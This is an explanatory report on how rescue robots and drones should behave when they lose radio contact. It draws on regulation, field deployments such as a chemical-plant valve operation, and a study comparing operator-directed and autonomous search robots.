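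The hardest requirement to meet is that it must be possible "at all times" to correct such a machine to keep it safe. A robot beyond radio range can comply if a button or an on-board monitor is enough, but not if the correction must come from a remote operator. The Regulation's new duties for autonomous mobile machinery raise the same difficulty. According to CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery manufacturers, they provide for a supervisor who receives information and alerts from the machine and can stop and restart it. This suits a tractor in a field with good reception, but not a robot that has lost contact. A manufacturer who wants a rescue robot to keep working without contact should agree on how these rules apply with the body that assesses the robot before selling it.

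#### Are emergency services exempt?

The Regulation exempts machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. It also exempts some equipment for nuclear installations if complying would undermine nuclear safety. This exemption could apply to a successor to Quince. The list of exemptions does not mention fire or rescue services.

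The police exemption depends on what the machine was designed for, so a commercial inspection robot would probably not become exempt just because a police force bought it. A fire service that builds a robot for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has a manufacturer's duties. A service could also take on those duties by adding software that lets a purchased robot work beyond radio range. This may be a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee the change and it creates a new hazard that calls for extra protective measures.

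### Triage software and drones

A robot that sorts casualties may also come under the EU's AI Act, which classes systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. The Act requires developers of such systems to manage risks, keep logs, test accuracy and make human oversight possible, but legislators postponed these duties, and they did not yet apply at the end of 2026. The Act exempts military and national-security uses, but has no general exemption for ambulance or fire services. Oversight will be hardest to arrange for a robot that acts on its own ranking of casualties while out of contact.

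The Machinery Regulation largely excludes aircraft, so drones mainly come under aviation law. The EU's basic aviation regulation leaves member states to regulate search-and-rescue and firefighting flights carried out for public authorities, so the rules for a lost link can differ between countries. In the US, a public agency can fly under the ordinary rules for small drones or seek separate authorisation to operate a public aircraft.

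Enclosed spaces are a partial exception. NIST starts its drone tests inside netted enclosures to avoid flying in national airspace, and a drone in a basement is similarly separate from other air traffic. It is no longer separate if it loses contact and leaves through a hole in the roof. Unless the team has permission to fly outside, the drone's geofence should cover the roof openings as well as the walls.

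## Whether a cut-off robot should act alone

Within the limits set by law, manufacturers and rescue services can largely choose what a robot does after a lost link. The argument for letting it act alone runs as follows:

1. Links fail in the places where rescuers most need robots.
2. A robot that only waits for its link to return loses time that victims don't have.
3. Robots can now act well enough without an operator.
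4. Rescue teams should therefore let cut-off robots act alone.

The evidence for the three premises varies a lot in strength. Even if all three were true, the conclusion would not follow for everything a robot can do.

### Where links fail and where they hold

The Solem and Quince got into trouble among steel and concrete, as we would expect from the argument. Robots in more open places often keep their links. In 2012, the European research project NIFTi used robots to inspect a church and a cathedral after earthquakes in northern Italy. Kruijff, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues (2014), in *Designing, developing, and deploying systems to support human–robot teams in disaster response*, report that they had no substantial problems with network coverage because they worked mostly in large open spaces. The project's first trial, in a mock tunnel accident, had suffered from poor connections and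 a fuse that blew every few minutes. The local fire chief told a newspaper in January 2011 that such robots would not play a role in disaster response in his lifetime. By August, after an exercise with a better system, he thought a first deployment was foreseeable.

The German Rescue Robotics Center, founded in 2018, brings together firefighters, researchers and companies. *German Rescue Robotics Center (DRZ)*, by Kruijff-Korbayová, Grafe and colleagues, lists two real deployments of the center's small drones, at heath and forest fires near the Dutch border in April 2020 and after an industrial fire in Berlin in February 2021, and describes the drones' data as exceptionally helpful. The center's partners develop autonomous flight but still treat reliable communication as indispensable. Their system uses Wi-Fi, mobile and other networks in parallel, so the robot can stay in contact if one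 fails.

Obstacles sometimes stop a robot before it gets far enough to lose contact with its operators. *Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall* (2021) reports that debris kept ground robots from advancing into a collapsed building in Cologne in 2009. Better radio or more autonomy would not have helped them much.

### The chemical plant mission

In late autumn 2024, two weeks after a fire at a German chemical plant, a damaged reactor there turned out to contain a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas. The crisis team wanted to make the reactor safe with an inert gas. To do that, they had to open a valve beside the reactor, but moving the valve might set off an explosion. Everyone had to stay about 200 m away.

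*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a task force that included the German Rescue Robotics Center opened the valve with a teleoperated tracked robot. The team first practised on a similar valve in another building. The robot could reach it only by raising itself on its flippers, at the risk of tipping over, so the plant's locksmith shop built an arm extension with a loop of metal rope at the end. The loop could pull the lever even if the operator's aim was slightly off. Two radio repeaters on nearby roofs carried the signal. The robot took about ten minutes to reach the valve in poor light, while a member of the plant's crisis team helped the operators identify the right reactor on camera. After the robot opened the valve, a drone outside filmed a flowmeter to confirm that the gas was flowing.

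A second drone was meant to give the operators another view inside the building, but the team abandoned that flight because the radio signal did not penetrate far enough. This supports the premise about links and suggests that counts of lost robots understate the problem, because they leave out flights abandoned in time. But autonomy would not have solved this drone's problem. The drone might have flown to the reactor by itself, but it couldn't have sent back the live pictures it was there to provide.

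The ground robot had a research package with lidar, thermal cameras and computers for mapping and exploration, but the team left it behind. The package communicated with the operator station by Wi-Fi, which the team could not set up over that distance in the time available, so the equipment that could have made the robot more autonomous needed a better radio link than teleoperation did. The team also worried about the package's housing, which was not hardened against corrosive air or firefighting water. This concern was justified, since the conditions inside damaged even the robot's own seals and tracks. A package designed to work without contact would not need Wi-Fi, but it would still need a tougher housing.

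Lichtenfeld and colleagues think that automatic driving to a chosen point would have been particularly useful because they already knew where the reactor was. It might have shortened the ten-minute drive and let the operators pay more attention to hazards. The operators would still have needed the practice run, the improvised tool and the person who knew the plant.

### What waiting costs

Waiting for contact to return does more harm when a victim is getting worse quickly. Suppose a robot stands still for half an hour before its link returns. If a trapped person's chance of survival halves every 24 hours, the delay lowers it by 1.4%. If it halves every two hours, the delay lowers it by 16%, and if it halves every ten minutes, as it might with severe bleeding, by 88%.

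A robot that acts alone by leaving to report a casualty may still not bring a medic in time. The premise that acting sooner could save a life is strongest for people who will die within hours, rather than minutes or days, and for those whom the robot can help directly.

Assuming a half-hour wait is also optimistic. A robot that has stopped in a radio shadow stays there until somebody moves a transmitter or fetches it, and nobody ever fetched the Solem. Waiting can use up the only opportunity to search, which lasted just 20 minutes for the Solem.

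These are good reasons not to wait indefinitely, but they don't justify continuing the search. A robot that waits for a minute and then backtracks avoids most of the drawbacks of waiting and needs much less autonomy than one that explores.

### Sixteen search missions

The most direct comparison of robots with and without an operator comes from CSIRO Data61, the SubT finalist that tied CERBERUS for the top score but lost on a tie-breaker. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) analysed 16 missions totalling ten hours. Four were earlier one-hour runs in natural caves in Queensland, and the other twelve were half-hour runs in a controlled experiment at an outdoor test site in Brisbane.

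In the experiment, one operator was responsible for three robots, or four in two of the runs. Some robots were tracked vehicles and others were four-legged Spots. The course had ramps, stairs, loose ground and narrow passages, and the researchers rearranged it each day. They hid 16 objects there, including ropes, helmets, drills and a mannequin. The two operators had each done about 100 runs before. Every day, each operator first made a run in which he could intervene whenever he liked, and then the robots explored the same course without his directions. In both kinds of run, the operator checked the robots' detections before reporting them, because the detection software raised many false alarms.

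| Pair of runs | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found without |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

The second total is 81 in the study, apparently because that figure includes two objects that missed the time limit. Either way, the robots did better with an operator, but one pair of runs accounts for seven of the eleven objects in the difference. In that pair, an extra obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the robots without an operator failed to explore the area beyond it. The operator thought the robots had needed only a short stretch of teleoperation past a chair, or perhaps a couple of waypoints. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 out of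 80 with an operator and 72 without. Three of the six pairs were ties, and the other three all favoured the operator, which would happen one time in eight even if operators made no difference.

#### What the operators did

Operators spent little time driving the robots directly. The study gives two figures for teleoperation, 7.6% and 1.25% of mission time, so the exact share is uncertain. For about 70% of the time, the robots operated under directed autonomy, in which the operator assigns tasks or marks priority areas and the robots work out how to get there. With this help, they covered 11% more ground and made their first find after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds without it.

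The operators intervened mainly to save time, to get robots through narrow gaps and to send them to areas they had missed. But one operator said he had probably stepped in more often because he was in a bad mood. In an earlier cave run, operators who didn't trust the autonomous driving took over and rolled the robots onto their sides or backs, damaging them.

Directing the robots also delayed the reports. An operator took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a new detection when he was directing the robots and 1 minute 8 seconds when he was not. The order of the runs may explain part of this difference, because by the second run he already knew where most of the objects were.

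#### Emergency stops and limits

Safety observers followed the robots and could stop them. The runs with an operator had two safety incidents: one robot tried to climb a steep ramp and another fell into a ditch. The runs without an operator had three: one robot got caught on equipment, one fell over, and one pulled on a temporary fence. Five incidents can't be split more evenly between two groups, so they are no evidence that the operators made the robots safer, although Robinson and colleagues count them as a lower rate of emergency stops for the human-robot teams.

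The incidents give a rough idea of the risk. The autonomous runs totaled 570 minutes of robot time, with an average of one incident every 190 minutes. (The study's figure of 371 minutes seems to include robot time from both kinds of run.) If that rate is constant, a robot has a 13% chance of at least one incident on a 26-minute trip, the longest that CERBERUS allowed out of contact, and at a real site nobody would be walking behind it to press the button.

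The experiment did not test a lost link. The researchers had placed radio relays around the course beforehand, so the robots could share maps and divide up the search. A cut-off robot would not have the other robots' maps. The operator would also be unable to check its detections, but that is less serious because the robot can store the pictures for someone to check later.

The cave runs suggest that the site can matter more than the operator, since the robots found only 16 of 44 objects there even with operators in charge. The caves differed from the Brisbane course in other ways too, and the software had improved by the time of the experiment. Still, the 94% and 82% success rates from Brisbane would poorly predict results in a collapsed building. It is therefore plausible that robots act well enough alone when exploring passable ground, but much less plausible in rubble.

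### Murphy's objection

Robin Murphy has argued for more autonomy in rescue robots since the World Trade Center response, but she rejects full autonomy for the first phase of a rescue. She explained why in June 2021, after part of an apartment tower collapsed in Surfside, Florida. *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert* (Demaitre, 2021) quotes her as saying that responders want to see in real time as they look for victims and structural damage. She said they would like robots to be easier to use but don't want full autonomy at that stage, "if ever".

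Her other reason is that disasters are too unpredictable. "We don't know how to model what we're looking for," she said, adding that she had seen something unexpected at every disaster. She also thought SubT and the DARPA Robotics Challenge focused on the wrong questions, because they dealt with mostly intact structures that are too dangerous for people, which are very different from collapsed ones. In a collapse, a robot may have to crawl through a space 30 to 60 cm wide, where there is no room for lasers and SLAM doesn't work.

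Wanting live pictures is a strong reason to preserve the link, but it isn't enough to decide what the robot should do after losing it. While the link is down, nobody can see anything in real time, whether the robot moves or stands still. If responders need live pictures, the robot should go back to where it can send them.

The argument from unpredictability is harder to answer, because a robot that loses contact also loses the person most likely to notice something unusual. The argument applies much more to searching a collapsed building than to backing out of a tunnel the robot has just driven through. A robot can't search well unless it recognises things that nobody described to it, but to retreat it mainly has to recognise the tunnel. Even that may be too difficult in a void where SLAM fails, and a tether is then a better solution than software.

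#### Murphy's Law of Autonomy

Murphy's field studies also led the systems engineer David Woods to propose a "law" named after her. As worded in Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011), the law is that any deployment of robots will "fall short of the target level of autonomy", which creates or worsens a shortage of ways to coordinate with people. In *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (2004), Woods, Tittle and colleagues argue that developers underestimate how much coordination their machines will need in complex settings.

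When one of CoSTAR's Spot robots fell at SubT while out of contact, its software's last resort was help from a supervisor it could not reach. RoboScout's autonomy also fell short in the DTC finals, where its operators drove by hand for almost 40% of each run, but this did little harm because the link worked and somebody was available to take over.

The claim that every deployment will fall short of its target is too strong as a law, because nobody can prove it and a team could avoid a shortfall on paper by setting a low target. It is more useful as planning advice. A team that expects its robot to return by itself should also decide in advance who will look for it, where and when, if it doesn't come back.

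### The case for mixing control

Murphy made her comments three months before the SubT final, where robots made finds beyond radio range. The final included some simulated earthquake damage, but most of the course was nothing like the narrow voids she described. In the Brisbane experiment, operators from CSIRO Data61 saw what their robots could do without them. Afterwards, they said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. One concluded that operators should "just leave them be" unless there is a clear reason to step in. Robinson and colleagues still recommend human-robot teams over full autonomy for now, so this SubT team only partly disagrees with Murphy.

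Advocates of variable autonomy reply that rescuers don't have to choose between the two. The German Rescue Robotics Center lets the operator change the robot's level of autonomy at any time, from direct teleoperation to full autonomy. Murphy wants something similar, and compares a good robot to a horse, which takes directions from its rider but places its own feet.

Responders seem to accept a robot acting alone more readily if they start out in control. In *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024), operators tried a robot designed to help dismantle drug labs. They liked being able to adjust its autonomy but felt more comfortable with teleoperation first and autonomy second. Autonomous mapping helped them even while they drove, because it marked rooms they had missed. In the Karlsruhe nuclear exercise, Chiou and colleagues found that responders cared most about reliability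 and were very cautious about technology that nobody had systematically evaluated.

If a team always teleoperates its robot while it has a link, the autonomous functions run for the first time when the link is lost, unsupervised and in the worst conditions, and nobody knows how they normally behave. The team could avoid this by letting the robot drive itself regularly in training and on easy stretches of real missions. One of the Brisbane operators recommended watching autonomous runs as training for new operators.

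### Relays, tethers and expendable robots

Rescue teams can also attack the problem from the other side, by making lost links rarer or less costly.

Relays helped at the chemical plant, but only outside. The team couldn't enter the building to extend the network, and brick walls with steel reinforcement weakened the signal. A robot can carry relays in, as several did at SubT, but each one is another device that can fail. If each of four hops works 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works 81% of the time. A second, independent chain would raise this to 97%, but the same wall or roof fall may cut both. Lichtenfeld and colleagues also suggest directional antennas and private 4G or 5G networks, if a team can set them up quickly.

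A tether suits the narrow voids that Murphy describes. A person outside can manage the line over distances of up to about 20 m, as at the World Trade Center, and the tether keeps the live view that responders want. It is more likely to snag on a route with many corners, as Quince's probably did on its way down through the reactor building.

Expendable robots make the loss of a robot easier to accept, though they don't prevent lost links. Murphy put the price of a useful drone at $1,000 to $3,000 and the minimum for a specialised ground robot at $100,000 to $150,000. If a $3,000 drone had a 20% chance of getting into a building and coming back with pictures, ten drones costing $30,000 in total would have an 89% chance of at least one success, provided their attempts were independent. They would not be independent if all ten drones had to fit through the same gap. Drones that crash inside may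 also injure someone or get in the way of rescuers.

Lichtenfeld and colleagues propose a cheaper version of the same idea, a disposable sensor module for a robust robot. The module could record a map and pictures for later use even if it could not transmit during the mission. The team kept its research package out of the plant to avoid damaging it, but could accept damage to a disposable module.

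| Alternative | Where it helps most | Main weakness | What the robot must still do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays | Long passages | Somebody or something must place them before contact ends | Return if a relay fails |
| Tether | Short, narrow voids | It can snag or break | Very little while the tether holds |
| Expendable robots | Sites with several ways in | A robot that doesn't return reports nothing | Get back into radio range |

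Only the tether nearly removes the need for autonomy, and only over short distances. The other two options work much better if the robot can at least find its own way back to a signal.

### Which actions to allow

Before letting a cut-off robot act alone, a rescue team has to compare the harm the robot might cause with the harm of leaving it where it is, as well as checking that the robot can do the task. The team is still responsible if it chooses a robot that always stops. *Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009) links both what a robot does and what it fails to do to the decisions of the people who build and deploy it. If a robot has found something it hasn't reported and stands still until its battery runs out, it does so because of a choice somebody made before the mission.

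Backtracking over ground the robot has just crossed needs the least justification, because it usually endangers little besides the robot, and what the robot reports once it regains contact may help a victim. Exploring further needs better evidence that the robot can cope with that kind of site, and touching people or equipment needs the strongest evidence.

What a robot should be allowed to do alone can also change during a mission. If the robot at the chemical plant had lost contact on its way to the valve, it could reasonably have backtracked. Once its rope loop was around the lever, backtracking might have pulled the valve open before anyone was ready, or jolted the reactor. The safest fallback would then have been to stop and hold still, and the operators would have had to select it before the robot reached for the lever.
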